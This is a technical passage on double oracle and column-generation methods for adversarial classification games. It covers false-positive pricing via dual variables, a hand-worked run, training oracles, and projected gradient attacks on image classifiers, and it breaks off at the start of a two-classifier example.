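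Deciding only how often each flight has a marshal on board is simpler, but it can produce frequencies that no schedule can achieve. *Security Games with Arbitrary Schedules* gives an example with five flights and three marshals. Each marshal must cover one of five permitted pairs of flights, and no flight may have two marshals. An earlier algorithm that uses the simpler method outputs full coverage of every flight, but no valid assignment covers more than four flights, so the best even coverage is 80 percent. *Branch-and-price with novel cuts, and a new Stackelberg Security Game* (2024) gives the same reason for listing whole strategies and adding them as needed, since the solution of a more compact program may be impossible to carry out.

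The air marshals' game is not zero-sum, so the program also needs yes-or-no variables to represent which target the attacker chooses. The algorithm branches on these choices and runs column generation within each branch, a combination called branch-and-price. A zero-sum game needs no branching, because one linear program covers all the attacker's choices.

On road networks, the loop often ends after a few dozen rounds. In one scenario from Černý and colleagues, a vehicle crosses part of eastern Ukraine on a network of 5,730 junctions. Double oracle took 19 rounds and 1.2 seconds when the adversary had the smallest budget for cutting roads, and 49 rounds and 2.7 seconds when it had the largest. On a Californian network about ten times the size, it took 140 rounds and 84 seconds with the largest budget. Both oracles solve well-studied problems here. The vehicle's oracle finds a shortest path,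 and the adversary's solves a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of items within a budget.

A closer example for training classifiers is boosting, which combines many weak classifiers, such as decision trees with a single question, into a weighted vote. *A Column Generation Algorithm for Boosting* (Bennett, Demiriz and Shawe-Taylor, 2000) formulates the choice of voting weights as a linear program, with a column for each weak classifier and a row for each training example. The dual variables are weights on the examples. The paper's algorithm, LPBoost, solves the program for the current classifiers, trains a new one on the weighted examples, adds it as a column and repeats. LPBoost is thus a one-sided double oracle, because the "attacker" can only choose from a fixed list of examples and so needs no oracle.

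Caltech's *LPBoost Class Reference* (2006) says the algorithm can stop when e ≥ ½(1 − 1/S), where e is the weighted error of the best new classifier and S is the sum of the dual variables before rescaling. This is the reduced-cost test written in terms of weighted error. When it is met, no remaining classifier does well enough on the weighted examples to improve the vote. Demiriz, Bennett and Shawe-Taylor (2002), in *Linear Programming Boosting via Column Generation*, report that the resulting votes use very few classifiers and that the computation required is competitive with that of AdaBoost, the standard boosting algorithm.

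*Linear Programming Boosting by Column and Row Generation* (Hatano and Takimoto, 2009) adds both classifiers and training examples gradually. In preliminary experiments, its algorithm outperformed both LPBoost and a leading linear-programming solver, especially when a small number of classifiers and examples determined the solution. Each row it adds is an example from a fixed training set. In double oracle, the attack has to construct each new row, and a weak attack may miss a row that would change the solution.

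### The price of a false alarm

The dual variables also show how to train under a false-positive limit. Let f(c) be the share of benign points that classifier c rejects, and let F be the limit on the mixture's expected false-positive rate. The learner's program gains one constraint:

p₁f(c₁) + … + pₘf(cₘ) ≤ F.

Its dual variable, μ, is the rate at which v would fall if the limit were looser. For example, if raising the limit from 1 to 1.1 percent lowers v by 0.004, then μ is 0.004/0.001 = 4. In the dual program, the constraint for each classifier becomes L(cⱼ, q) + μf(cⱼ) ≥ w, and the attacker maximises w − μF. At the optimum, w = v + μF, so a new classifier is worth adding when

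L(c, q) + μf(c) < v + μF.

In other words, μ is the price of false alarms, and a candidate's cost is its expected loss plus μ times its false-positive rate. This removes an obstacle that the limit had created, namely that the best response to a fixed attack may be a mixture. The oracle can now return the single classifier with the lowest cost, and the linear program works out how often to use it. (The learner's side of the gap then becomes L(c*, q) + μf(c*) − μF.)

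Suppose that missing attack aᵢ causes a loss of gᵢ and that there are N benign points. A classifier's loss is then the sum of qᵢgᵢ over the attacks it misses, plus μ/N for each benign point it rejects. This is a weighted count of training errors, so each attack should have weight qᵢgᵢ and each benign point μ/N, which gives the benign data a total weight of μ.

Šilhavý tried two fixed weights for the benign points, 1 and 1/N, on his one-dimensional problem with two maxima, five benign points and a limit of 1 percent. The run ended at 0.832 with a weight of 1 and at 0.792 with a weight of 1/5, and the exact value is 0.791. He suspected that the best weight depends on how much the benign points are worth to the attacker.

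The dual variable μ confirms this and gives the weight. The most valuable benign point is worth 0.832 to an attacker who copies it. In the optimal solution, the learner rejects that point 5 percent of the time, which uses up the limit (0.05 × 1/5 = 0.01), and the attacker expects 0.95 × 0.832 ≈ 0.791. Loosening the limit by a small δ would let the learner reject the point 5δ more often, reducing the attacker's expected gain by 5 × 0.832 × δ. So μ is about 4.16, or 0.832 per benign point. With a weight of 1, rejecting the point is penalized more than missing the attack, so the learner never finds the classifier it needs, while a weight of 0.2 makes catching the attack the better choice in training.

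However, no fixed weight is right throughout a run. Suppose the learner starts with a classifier that accepts only the five benign points, and the attacker copies the most valuable one. The learner raises no false alarms yet, so μ = 0. Training then ignores the benign data and returns a classifier that rejects everything. The learner can use it only 1 percent of the time, which lowers v to 0.824 and raises μ to 0.83. With this weight, the best candidate rejects only the copied point, for a penalty of 0.83/5 ≈ 0.17. Adding that classifier lowers v to 0.791 and raises μ to 4.16. Updating the weight from μ in every round would take one extra line of code, but Šilhavý kept a weight of 1 in his later experiments, noting that the resulting classifiers have lower false-positive rates.

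### A run worked by hand

One of Adam and colleagues' test games is small enough to solve by hand, because both oracles have exact formulas. The attacker chooses a number x and the learner a number y, both between −1 and 1, and the learner's loss is

u(x, y) = 5xy − 2x² − 2xy² − y.

In equilibrium the attacker always plays 0.2, while the learner plays 1 with probability 0.78 and −1 with probability 0.22. The value is a loss of −0.48, which is a gain for the learner. In the run below, both lists start with the single number 0.

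| Round | Attacker's mixture | Learner's mixture | v | Attacker's best response | Learner's best response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, for 0 | 1, for −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.75, for 0.125 | 1, for −1 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 0 (5/9), 0.75 (4/9) | 0 (1/2), 1 (1/2) | −0.5 | 0.375, for −0.219 | −1, for −1.833 | 1.615 |
| 4 | 0 (7/15), 0.375 (8/15) | 1 (0.775), −1 (0.225) | −0.55 | 0.1875, for −0.480 | 1 or −1, for −0.55 | 0.070 |
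| 5 | 0.1875 (14/15), 0.375 (1/15) | 1 (0.8125), −1 (0.1875) | −0.484 | 0.28125, for −0.467 | 1 or −1, for −0.484 | 0.018 |

In round 1, the restricted game has one entry, u(0, 0) = 0. Against y = 0 the loss is −2x², which is highest at x = 0, so the attacker adds no new strategy. Against x = 0 the loss is −y, so the learner's best response is y = 1.

In round 2, the learner switches to 1. The loss is then 3x − 2x² − 1, which is highest at x = 0.75, where it is 0.125. The learner already has a best reply to x = 0. For the moment it is worse off than at the start, when it played 0 and its worst-case loss was 0.

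**Round 3.** The restricted game now has two strategies on each side:

| Loss | y = 0 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0 | −1 |
| x = 0.75 | −1.125 | 0.125 |

If the learner plays 0 half the time, both attacks yield a loss of −0.5. The attacker makes the learner indifferent by playing 0 with probability 5/9. Against the learner's even mixture, the loss is −2x² + 1.5x − 0.5, which is highest at x = 0.375. Against the attacker's mixture, the loss is ⅔y − ⅔y² − ½, which is lowest at y = −1. The learner's list had no negative numbers yet, so this response greatly lowers its loss, and the gap reaches its maximum.

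In round 4, the learner drops 0 and mixes 1 with −1. Its loss against any attacker with a positive average x is concave in y, so its best response is always at one end of the range and it needs no more strategies. Its two strategies do equally well when the attacker's average is 0.2, which the attacker gets by mixing 0 and 0.375.

In round 5, the attacker replaces 0 with 0.1875, which brings its two numbers closer to 0.2. The learner adjusts its probabilities, and the gap falls to 0.018.

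The rest of the run is a binary search. In each round the attacker mixes the two listed numbers on either side of 0.2, and its best response is the point midway between them. If these two numbers are d apart, the gap is d²/2, so halving d divides the gap by four. The gap would fall below one millionth in round 13 but never reach zero, because repeated halving never lands on 0.2. This agrees with the theorem of Adam and colleagues that a game with a continuous loss ends after finitely many rounds if epsilon is above zero but may take infinitely many if epsilon is zero. They leave the general speed of convergence as an open problem.

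A program should not rely on steady progress. In the early rounds, the gap rose twice before it fell, and v rose when attacks were added and fell when the learner found new strategies. The program should also not delete strategies as soon as they leave the support, since the learner's strategy 0 dropped out in round 2 and returned with probability 1/2 in round 3.

The mixtures may never converge, even as the gap closes. Adam and colleagues show this with a game in which one player's strategy set contains two copies of the same interval. An oracle can alternate forever between returning a point from the first copy and one from the second. Neural networks have a similar ambiguity, since swapping two hidden units changes the weights without changing the classifier. The gap is therefore a better quantity to monitor than the distance between successive mixtures.

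### Updating both players at once or in turn

In the run above, both players responded in every round. They can also take turns, with one oracle run per round, so that each player sees the other's latest response before choosing their own. Šilhavý compared the two versions on his two-dimensional problem with two maxima, using a support vector machine as the classifier. Simultaneous updates reached 0.921 after 104 rounds, almost exactly the true value, while turn-taking stopped at 5.0 after 8 rounds.

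He attributes the failure to what the learner trained against. The attacker has two peaks, each worth 10. When the players took turns, the learner trained only against the newest attack, so each classifier protected one side. In the fourth round, the restricted solution mixed two attacks and two classifiers, but it was the attacker's turn, and the learner never responded to that mixture. The final value of 5 fits this explanation: if each of two classifiers blocks one peak and the learner picks between them at random, an attack on either peak succeeds half the time. When the players updated simultaneously, the learner trained against attacks on both sides at once and found classifiers that blocked both.

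The stopping rule probably contributed. Turn-taking should stop only after both oracles have failed to improve on the same pair of mixtures. With exact oracles, this rule prevents it from stopping at a wrong answer. In the hand-worked game, if the attacker moves first, it finds nothing better than 0, and a program that stops at the first failure ends with a value of 0 instead of −0.48. If the learner then gets its turn, the run continues and finds the same strategies as before. It confirms the gap of 0.018 after nine oracle calls, compared with ten for simultaneous updates.

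On the two-dimensional linear problem, turn-taking needed 122 oracle calls, almost a third fewer than the 180 needed with simultaneous updates. It took more rounds, 122 instead of 90, but each round ran one oracle instead of two. The attacker has only one best target in this problem, so the learner doesn't need to defend two sides at once, and each player benefits from seeing the other's latest strategy before responding. Šilhavý still used simultaneous updates in the rest of his experiments because they were more robust.

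Turn-taking loses its advantage if the two oracles can run in parallel on separate machines. If each oracle call took equally long, simultaneous updates would take as long as 90 calls and turn-taking as long as 122. Simultaneous updates are therefore the sensible default, and turn-taking is worth trying when the oracles have to share one machine.

### Choosing the starting lists

The convergence proof holds for any non-empty starting lists, but the choice of lists can greatly affect the number of rounds. Adam and colleagues found this in the Colonel Blotto game, in which two players each divide an army among several battlefields. In their version, a player wins a battlefield outright by exceeding the opponent's share there by at least a fixed margin m, and smaller differences count in proportion.

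With three equal battlefields and a winning margin of m = 1/32, the algorithm converged much faster from the three "corner" strategies, each of which sends the whole army to one battlefield, than from a random division. A best response to a division (y₁, y₂, y₃) sends m more than the opponent to two battlefields and 2m less to the third, for example (y₁ + m, y₂ + m, y₃ − 2m). This wins two battlefields by exactly the necessary margin. Every such response differs from the opponent's division by multiples of m, so because the corners lie on a grid with spacing m, all the responses that follow from them do too. The equilibrium that the algorithm found lies on the same grid. A random starting point is usually off the grid, and the responses to it may never land on it.

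When Adam and colleagues put the whole grid on both starting lists, the first restricted solution was already an equilibrium, and the algorithm stopped after one round. This works only for small games. The grid has 561 points for three battlefields and a margin of 1/32. For ten battlefields it has more than 2 million points, even with a margin of 1/16, although its ten corners are still easy to list.

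Classifier games seldom have such a convenient grid, but a designer usually knows some good strategies in advance. The learner's list can start with the classifier already in use and, if there is a false-positive limit, the classifier that accepts everything. The attacker's list can start with attacks that have worked before.

Including the current classifier also provides a safeguard. Frost and colleagues start the defending team's list with its ordinary play, in which every player sees the whole map, so the equilibrium can be no worse for the defence than this baseline. The final strategy reduced the expected number of captured flags from 1 to 0 on a small grid and from 2 to 0 on a street map with 200 junctions.

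The safeguard applies once the attacker's oracle can no longer find an attack that beats v. The learner's mixture then has a worst-case loss of v, and every listed classifier, including the starting one, has a loss of at least v against the attacker's mixture. Before then, the mixture can be worse than the starting classifier, as in round 2 of the hand-worked run. If the attacker's oracle is weak, the safeguard can appear to hold too early, because the oracle may miss attacks that beat v.

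## Finding the learner's best response by training a classifier

The attacker's mixture q stays fixed while the learner's oracle runs, so finding a best response to it is an ordinary training problem. The training data are the benign examples plus the attacker's listed inputs, and each attack's weight depends on its probability in q.

### The weighted training problem

With the weights derived earlier, where gᵢ is the loss from missing attack aᵢ and μ is the price of false alarms, the oracle looks for parameters θ that

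minimise q₁g₁ℓ(θ, a₁) + … + qₙgₙℓ(θ, aₙ) + (μ/N)[ℓ(θ, b₁) + … + ℓ(θ, b_N)],

where b₁, …, b_N are the benign points and ℓ is a training loss that is low when the classifier gives the right label.

The intruder sends 3 gigabytes in bulk 40 percent of the time and trickles out 2 gigabytes the other 60 percent, so each attack has a weight of 1.2 (0.4 × 3 = 0.6 × 2). If μ is 4 and there are 1,000 legitimate transfers, each transfer has a weight of 0.004. Catching one of the attacks is then worth up to 300 false alarms in the training data.

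When the attacker alters images, each altered image keeps the correct label of its original. Leaving an image unchanged is one of the permitted alterations, so no separate benign set is necessary. The weight of each alteration is its probability divided by the number of images.

Most training libraries accept such weights. Drawing each training batch from the attacker's mixture instead gives the same gradient on average. Neither method trains on attacks with zero probability, so the new classifier may fail on attacks that earlier classifiers had learned to stop. This does little harm, because the earlier classifiers and attacks are still on the lists, and the next linear program includes them all.

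Training needs a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, because an error count has no useful gradient. The program should still evaluate the finished classifier by the loss in the payoff table, plus μ times the classifier's false-positive rate. Otherwise it may add a classifier that is more confident than the listed ones but makes just as many errors. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* argues for a similar separation in adversarial training, where the classifier minimises a smooth loss and the attacker maximises the errors themselves, which makes the game non-zero-sum. In double oracle, the table can stay zero-sum if only the learner's oracle uses the smooth loss.

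### Weights that fade and classifiers that memorise

Weighting the examples may have little lasting effect on a deep network. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that example weights affect a network early in training but lose influence with further passes through the data, as long as the network can separate the classes. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a theoretical explanation based on the kind of solution that gradient descent favours. According to *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), training on linearly separable data leads to the boundary with the widest margin, whatever the weights.

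This is less serious for double oracle than it sounds. If a network classifies every listed attack and every benign point correctly, it is a best response on those data however they are weighted. If the attacker copies a benign point exactly, no classifier can get both right, so the data are not separable and the weights still affect training. A problem remains when an attack is very close to a benign point and the network memorises both, because it then has no training errors but may reject new legitimate inputs nearby.

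Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large network weights, partly restores the effect of the example weights. Batch normalisation does too, but dropout does not. They object that the effect of the example weights then depends on the strength of the penalty, and nobody knows which strength is right. A designer who uses L2 regularisation should therefore choose the strength by the classifier's loss on held-out data.

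Held-out data are necessary. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) cites evidence that adversarial training can overfit severely, with few errors on attacked training examples and many on attacked new ones. The risk is greater when the attacker's mixture has only a few points, because a flexible classifier can reject a tiny region around each one and accept everything else.

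Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues (2018) met this problem in *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* when they applied a variant of double oracle to generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one network generates fake data and a second, the discriminator, tries to tell it from real data. The discriminators overfitted, so in every round the researchers added points drawn at random from a box around the data and labelled them as fake. This method also suits Šilhavý's game, where the learner loses nothing by rejecting regions without benign data. It is less useful for images, since random pixels look nothing like an altered photograph.

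### Starting afresh or from the previous network

Šilhavý started each network from the previous round's weights. This saves time, because the network already accepts most of the benign data, but successive classifiers may be near-copies, which are of little use in a mixture. *DO-GAN* (Aung, Wang and colleagues, 2021) instead started from random weights in every round. For real image data, it trained each new network for a single pass through the data.

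Random starts give more varied networks, but some starts fail. Oliehoek and colleagues, who also used random starts, discarded any response that did not beat the current mixture and ran for a fixed number of rounds, so one failed start could not end the run. If computing time allows, the learner's oracle can train one network from each kind of start and return the one with the lower loss.

### How much capacity the learner needs

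Šilhavý tested three types of classifier on problems whose exact values he knew. He varied their capacity by changing the maximum depth of decision trees, the degree of the polynomial in support vector machines (SVMs), and the number of hidden units in neural networks with one hidden layer. For the two-dimensional problems, the table gives each type's final value closest to the exact one and the smallest capacity that reached it. He stopped any run that took more than 24 hours.

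| Problem | Exact value | Decision tree | SVM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2.003 | 2.003 (depth 4) | 2.003 (degree 4) | 2.376 (20 units) |
| One maximum | 6.224 | 6.224 (depth 7) | 6.318 (degree 2) | 6.835 (10 units) |
| Two maxima | 0.921 | 1.191 (depth 8) | 0.921 (degree 2) | 4.598 (9 units) |

On the linear problem in three dimensions, trees of depth 1 ended at 3.163, trees of depth 4 at 1.993, and trees of depth 6 or more at the exact value of 1.842. The run at depth 6 took 432 rounds.

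The shape of the boundary matters as much as its complexity. In the problem with two maxima, the benign points lie in a band between the attacker's two peaks. A quadratic boundary can follow both sides of the band, but a tree splits on one coordinate at a time and has to approximate the slanted edges with many small steps. In three dimensions, trees of depth 7 still gave a value of 8.692, compared with an exact value of 0.871. SVMs had more trouble with the single-maximum problem, where they had to cut out the space between clusters of benign points near the corners.

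More capacity did not always help. On the three-dimensional problem with two maxima, SVMs of degree 3 ended at 0.868, which matches the exact value within the stopping tolerance, but those of degree 5 ended at 1.297. Šilhavý attributes such results to overfitting and to the term in SVM training that favours simple boundaries, which can leave separable points misclassified. SVMs of degree 2 ended at 0.751, which is too low to be correct, so the attacker's search must have missed a stronger attack.

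The neural networks did worse than their capacity can explain. On the one-dimensional linear problem, a tree with a single cut reaches the exact value of 1.396. A network with one hidden unit can represent any such cut, yet the run with one unit ended at 9.899 and the run with 20 units at 1.503. The weights on the benign data were the same, so the training is probably at fault. The attacker's best responses move closer and closer to the most valuable benign point, and in one of the tree runs they came within 0.00003 of it. A tree can cut anywhere in that gap, but a network needs very large weights to change its output over so short a distance, and gradient descent is slow to reach them. These were tiny networks on problems with at most three features, so the results are little evidence of how large networks would perform on images.

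### The equilibrium of a weaker model class

If the learner's oracle is too weak, the loop still converges, but to the equilibrium of a game in which the learner has only the classifiers its oracle can find. Šilhavý's trees of depth 1 show this on the problem with one maximum. In d dimensions, the benign points form d + 1 clusters of equal size near the corners, and the attacker's best point, worth 10, is in the middle. A tree with one cut can catch that point only by also rejecting at least one whole cluster, which holds 1/(d + 1) of the benign data.

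Under the 1 percent false-positive limit, the learner can use such trees only 2 percent of the time in one dimension, 3 percent in two and 4 percent in three. The attacker should then expect 9.8, 9.7 and 9.6. Šilhavý's runs ended at 9.799, 9.699 and 9.599 within ten rounds. The loop solved the game for single-cut trees almost exactly, but without that restriction the exact values are 7.119, 6.224 and 5.958.

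Oliehoek and colleagues call such an outcome a resource-bounded Nash equilibrium, a pair of mixtures that neither player can improve on with the model class and computing time available to its oracle. They prove that their variant of double oracle can stop only at such a pair, and that the pair is an epsilon-equilibrium of the full game if both oracles always come within epsilon of a true best response. A network whose training gets stuck counts as a weak oracle, even if some setting of its weights would solve the problem.

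The course of a run can hint at whether the learner's oracle limited the result. With trees of depth 7 on the two-dimensional problem with one maximum, the attacker's best-response gain fell slowly for about 50 rounds, quickly until about round 180, and then slowly again as deeper trees trimmed the remaining space. On the problem with two maxima, runs that ended far from the exact value looked like the first slow phase alone. A more direct test is to call the learner's oracle again on the final q, with a larger model and longer training. If it finds a better classifier, the earlier result reflected the oracle's limits.

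### Accepting a classifier too early

Double oracle only needs an improvement to continue, so training could in principle stop as soon as the new classifier does better against q than every classifier on the list. Šilhavý tried this with trees, increasing the depth until one did, but it failed almost every time.

His example is the one-dimensional problem with one maximum, which has five benign points near 1 and five near 9. The attacker plays 5, for a gain of 10. A tree with one cut can separate 5 from the upper cluster and reject everything below the cut. This tree catches the attack, so its loss against q is zero and the oracle accepts it. But it also rejects half of the benign points, so the linear program can use it only 2 percent of the time, and so v falls from 10 to 9.8.

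The attacker's best response is still 5, which is already on its list. The learner's oracle cannot add anything either, because no tree can have a loss below zero. The run therefore ends with a value of almost 10. The learner never tries a tree with two cuts, which would reject only the middle.

The acceptance test fails because it ignores false alarms. Loosening the false-positive limit by a small δ would let the learner use the bad tree 2δ more often and would lower v by 20δ, so μ is 20. The bad tree's loss plus μ times its false-positive rate is then 0 + 20 × 0.5 = 10, which is exactly the threshold for a useful classifier, v + μF = 9.8 + 20 × 0.01 = 10. The tree with two cuts has no loss and no false alarms, so its total is 0 and it is worth adding. If the test had included false alarms in this way, the program would have continued.

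The log of such a run is short and ends with v close to what the attacker gets against no defence. The attacker's best response is the same in successive rounds. The clearest sign is a classifier that has no loss against q but a very low probability in the learner's mixture. That probability equals the false-positive limit divided by the classifier's false-positive rate (here 0.01/0.5 = 0.02). A shallow tree produces the same log even when it is fully trained. To find out whether the cause is too little training or too small a model class, the operator can repeat the call with the same class and more training, and then with a larger class.

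Šilhavý's networks had the same problem when the oracle accepted the first one that beat the list by 0.5 percent. Some runs failed within a few rounds, much more often when the starting weights were random. The others quickly dropped to near the exact value and then improved slowly. Reducing the weight on benign data brought them closer to it but increased the risk of failure.

The remedy was to train for longer. When Šilhavý let each tree grow until further depth changed the weighted error by less than 0.1, every run reached the exact value with about the minimum depth needed. Training the networks until their loss levelled off also prevented the sudden failures, but made no other clear difference to the results. Long training weakens the effect of the example weights in deep networks, so it is better to stop training those when the loss on held-out data stops falling.

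### Architecture search with a list of ten

For deep networks, Aung and colleagues let the oracle choose the architecture as well as the weights. Their paper, which *IEEE Transactions on Image Processing* published in 2025, builds on AdvRush, a search method that favours architectures whose loss changes smoothly as the input changes. Each call to the learner's oracle has four steps:

1. **Start** with a "supernet", a large network in which each connection blends several candidate operations, such as different convolutions.
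2. **Search** by alternating between two updates. One adjusts the network's weights to lower the training loss, and the other adjusts the blend to lower the validation loss. After 50 warm-up iterations, the second update also includes AdvRush's smoothness term, multiplied by 0.01.
3. **Fix the architecture** by converting the blend into definite operations, using a procedure from an earlier search method called DARTS.
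4. **Fine-tune** the resulting network on inputs altered by attacks drawn from the attacker's current mixture, using each batch several times in a row.

The program then computes the new network's cross-entropy loss against the listed attacks and solves the restricted game again. In the printed algorithm, the attacker's probabilities q appear only in the fine-tuning step. The architecture search therefore supplies a good and possibly different starting network, and most of the adaptation to q happens during fine-tuning.

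To save memory, each list is limited to ten strategies. When a list exceeds its limit, the program follows a rule from *DO-GAN* and deletes the strategy with the lowest probability, or all of them if several tie. A strategy can have a low probability without being dominated, so the program may delete one that the learner needs again later, as in the hand-worked run. The abstracts of both papers nevertheless describe the rule as pruning weakly dominated strategies.

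Aung and colleagues found in their GAN experiments that a short list can stop the loop from converging. On a toy problem with eight clusters of points, a limit of five made the program repeatedly add and delete imperfect responses without converging. With a limit of ten it finished in 0.56 GPU hours, and with 15 it took 1.00. Ten was a compromise that suited one small GAN problem, so a designer should test the limit again for classifiers.

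The 2025 paper reports running times only for its image generators. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, the full method took 32 GPU hours with a limit of five networks per player and 54 hours with a limit of ten. In the *DO-GAN* experiments, one version with pruning took 119 GPU hours for 288 rounds on the same data, or about 25 minutes per round, with one pass of training for each player. Without pruning, it would have had to store nearly 300 networks for each player. A classifier oracle that repeats an architecture search in every round would probably take more GPU time.

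### Mixtures of hundreds of classifiers

Without a limit on the list, the learner's final mixture can contain hundreds of classifiers, as it did in some of Šilhavý's experiments. Classifying an input takes hardly any longer, since the operator draws and runs only one classifier. But the operator has to store all of them and keep them ready. If each is a network with 10 million 4-byte parameters, 300 of them take up 12 gigabytes.

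Šilhavý noticed that many of these classifiers were unnecessary because another on the list dominated each one, meaning it did at least as well on every listed attack. He suggests removing dominated classifiers during the run, which would also speed it up, but warns that the comparison has to include false-positive rates. A classifier that catches fewer attacks may still be valuable because it raises fewer false alarms. Even a correct comparison covers only the attacks found so far, so moving dominated classifiers to disk is safer than deleting them.

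Some of the excess classifiers may come from the solver. With a false-positive limit, the linear program always has an optimal solution that uses at most one more classifier than the number of listed attacks that tie for the highest loss. The simplex method returns such a solution, whereas interior-point methods can spread the probability over many equally good classifiers. Šilhavý proposes including the number of classifiers in the objective. This requires a yes-or-no variable for each classifier and makes the program much harder to solve, so it is more practical to do it once, after the last round.

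After shortening the list, the operator should recompute the probabilities against fresh attacks. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* gives a simple algorithm for a fixed list of K classifiers. It attacks the current mixture, measures each classifier's loss on that attack, and shifts probability away from the classifiers with the highest losses. After T steps, the best mixture found has a worst-case loss within

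2δ + 2M√K/√T

of the lowest possible for that list, where M is the highest possible loss and δ is the error in the losses measured on the attack. With M = 1 and an exact attack, the bound guarantees a result within 0.1 after 4,000 steps for ten classifiers, but only after 40,000 for a hundred.

Finding the best attack, the other half of each round, also takes more computation when the mixture is larger. To find that attack by following gradients, the program has to pass the input through every classifier in the support at each step, so attacking 300 networks takes about 300 times as much computation as attacking one.

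## Finding the attacker's best response with a gradient attack

Against the learner's mixture p, the attacker's oracle has to find, for each labelled example x, the alteration δ in a permitted set S that will

maximise p₁L(c₁, x + δ) + … + pₘL(cₘ, x + δ).

The set S of allowed alterations usually contains every δ of size at most r. Under the Euclidean norm, size means the length of δ, and under the maximum norm it means the largest change to any one pixel. The attacker can alter each example separately, so attacking 1,000 images takes 1,000 independent searches.

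Like the learner's training, the search follows the gradient of a smooth surrogate loss ℓ, such as cross-entropy, but the program should use L to score the points that the search finds.

### The projected gradient step

The projected gradient attack starts at δ = 0 or at a random point of S and repeats three operations:

1. **Compute the gradient** of the mixture's expected surrogate loss, g = p₁∇ℓ(c₁, x + δ) + … + pₘ∇ℓ(cₘ, x + δ).
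2. **Take a step** of size η in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
3. **Project** the result onto S by replacing it with the nearest permitted alteration.

For a Euclidean ball, the step is ηg/‖g‖. If the new δ is longer than r, the projection multiplies it by r/‖δ‖, which shortens it to length r without changing its direction.

For the maximum norm, each coordinate can move by η independently, so the step adds η where g is positive and subtracts η where it is negative. The projection then clips each coordinate to the range from −r to r. For example, if r = 8, η = 2, δ = (7, 0) and g = (3, −0.1), the step gives (9, −2) and clipping gives (8, −2).

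An altered image must also have valid pixel values. Under the maximum norm, one more clip ensures this. Under the Euclidean norm, shortening δ and then clipping the pixels gives a permitted image, but not always the nearest one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) derive the exact projection in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*.

### Step size, number of steps and restarts

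Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained networks against this attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and their settings are still a useful starting point. On MNIST, which contains handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, they used r = 0.3 and 40 steps of size 0.01. On CIFAR-10, where pixel values run from 0 to 255, they used r = 8 and trained with 7 steps of size 2.

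In some later tests they took 100 steps of 2.5r/100, so that the attack could reach the edge of the ball from any starting point. The steps add up to 2.5r, and the ball is only 2r across. The 40 steps on MNIST cover at most 0.4, so an attack that starts at one end of the range cannot reach the other end, 0.6 away.

A restart runs the attack again from a new random point and keeps the better result. The table gives the accuracy of their MNIST network under attack.

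| Steps | Restarts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

The weakest setting missed more than a third of the errors that the strongest found (an error rate of 6.8 percent against 10.7 percent). On CIFAR-10, increasing the attack from 7 steps to 20 lowered accuracy from 50.0 to 45.8 percent.

In double oracle, one run should start from the listed attack that does best against p. The oracle then returns an attack at least as good as any on its list, provided it keeps the best point it visits. Attacking a mixture of ten classifiers on 10,000 images, with 20 steps and 10 restarts per image, takes 20 million gradient computations, so it makes sense to use fewer steps and restarts in early rounds and more when the loop is about to stop.

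Aung and colleagues found the attack too slow for training, so they replaced it with a method that gets the gradients for the attack and for the network's weights from the same computation. Their fine-tuning step therefore uses each batch several times in a row.

### How far to trust the attack

Mądry and colleagues restarted the projected gradient attack 100,000 times on each of several images. They found many separate local maxima, but the loss was nearly the same at all of them. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do significantly better, and therefore that a network that withstood this one would withstand the others too. They acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher loss could exist, but expected gradient methods to have trouble finding them.

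Their own paper contains a counterexample, which they discuss in a later version. Against their MNIST network, the attack found almost no alterations that fooled it under the Euclidean norm, even at r = 4.5, where the alterations were large enough to change what digit a person would see. An attack that uses only the network's outputs did much better. They suspect that the network had learned to threshold its input pixels, which hides the gradient.

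Other researchers have since broken many defences with adaptive attacks, which they design for each particular defence. *Lattice Climber Attack* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2025) lists several randomised defences that failed this way, including one that had won a 2017 competition by transforming its inputs at random. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, exposed weaknesses in more defences. On two image datasets, the attack in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir) succeeds on every input where AutoAttack does and on some others, and it runs five times faster, mainly because it chooses more carefully which wrong class to aim for.

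The conjecture has held up best for single networks trained against the attack itself. A mixture of classifiers is harder to attack, and the attack can fail on it even when every gradient is correct.

### Averaging losses, probabilities or raw scores

The formula for g averages the classifiers' losses. A program can instead average their predicted probabilities, or their raw scores (the numbers that a network converts into probabilities), and compute one loss from the average.

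The choice of what to average affects how much each classifier influences the attack. Suppose there are two classes and a classifier gives the right one a probability of s. Its weight in the gradient is proportional to 1 − s if the program averages losses and to s(1 − s) if it averages probabilities. If one classifier is already fooled, with s = 0.01, and another is still right, with s = 0.6, averaging losses gives them weights of 0.99 and 0.4, so the attack still focuses mostly on the fooled classifier. Averaging probabilities gives weights of about 0.01 and 0.24, so the attack focuses on the classifier that is still right. Averaging raw scores applies no such factor, but a classifier whose scores are on a larger scale then dominates the gradient.

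In practice the difference is often small. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) compared averaging losses with averaging probabilities on nine mixtures of CIFAR-10 networks, and the measured accuracies never differed by more than half a percentage point. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* recommends averaging raw scores rather than losses when attacking a mixture. The learner's mixture doesn't depend on how the attacker averages, so the oracle can try all three and keep the best result.

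### A failure with two classifiers

Averaging fails on the earlier example, where the attacker may move the point (0.3, 0.3) by up to 0.35. The learner picks classifier A or classifier B with equal probability. Classifier A checks that the first coordinate is above zero, and classifier B checks the second.
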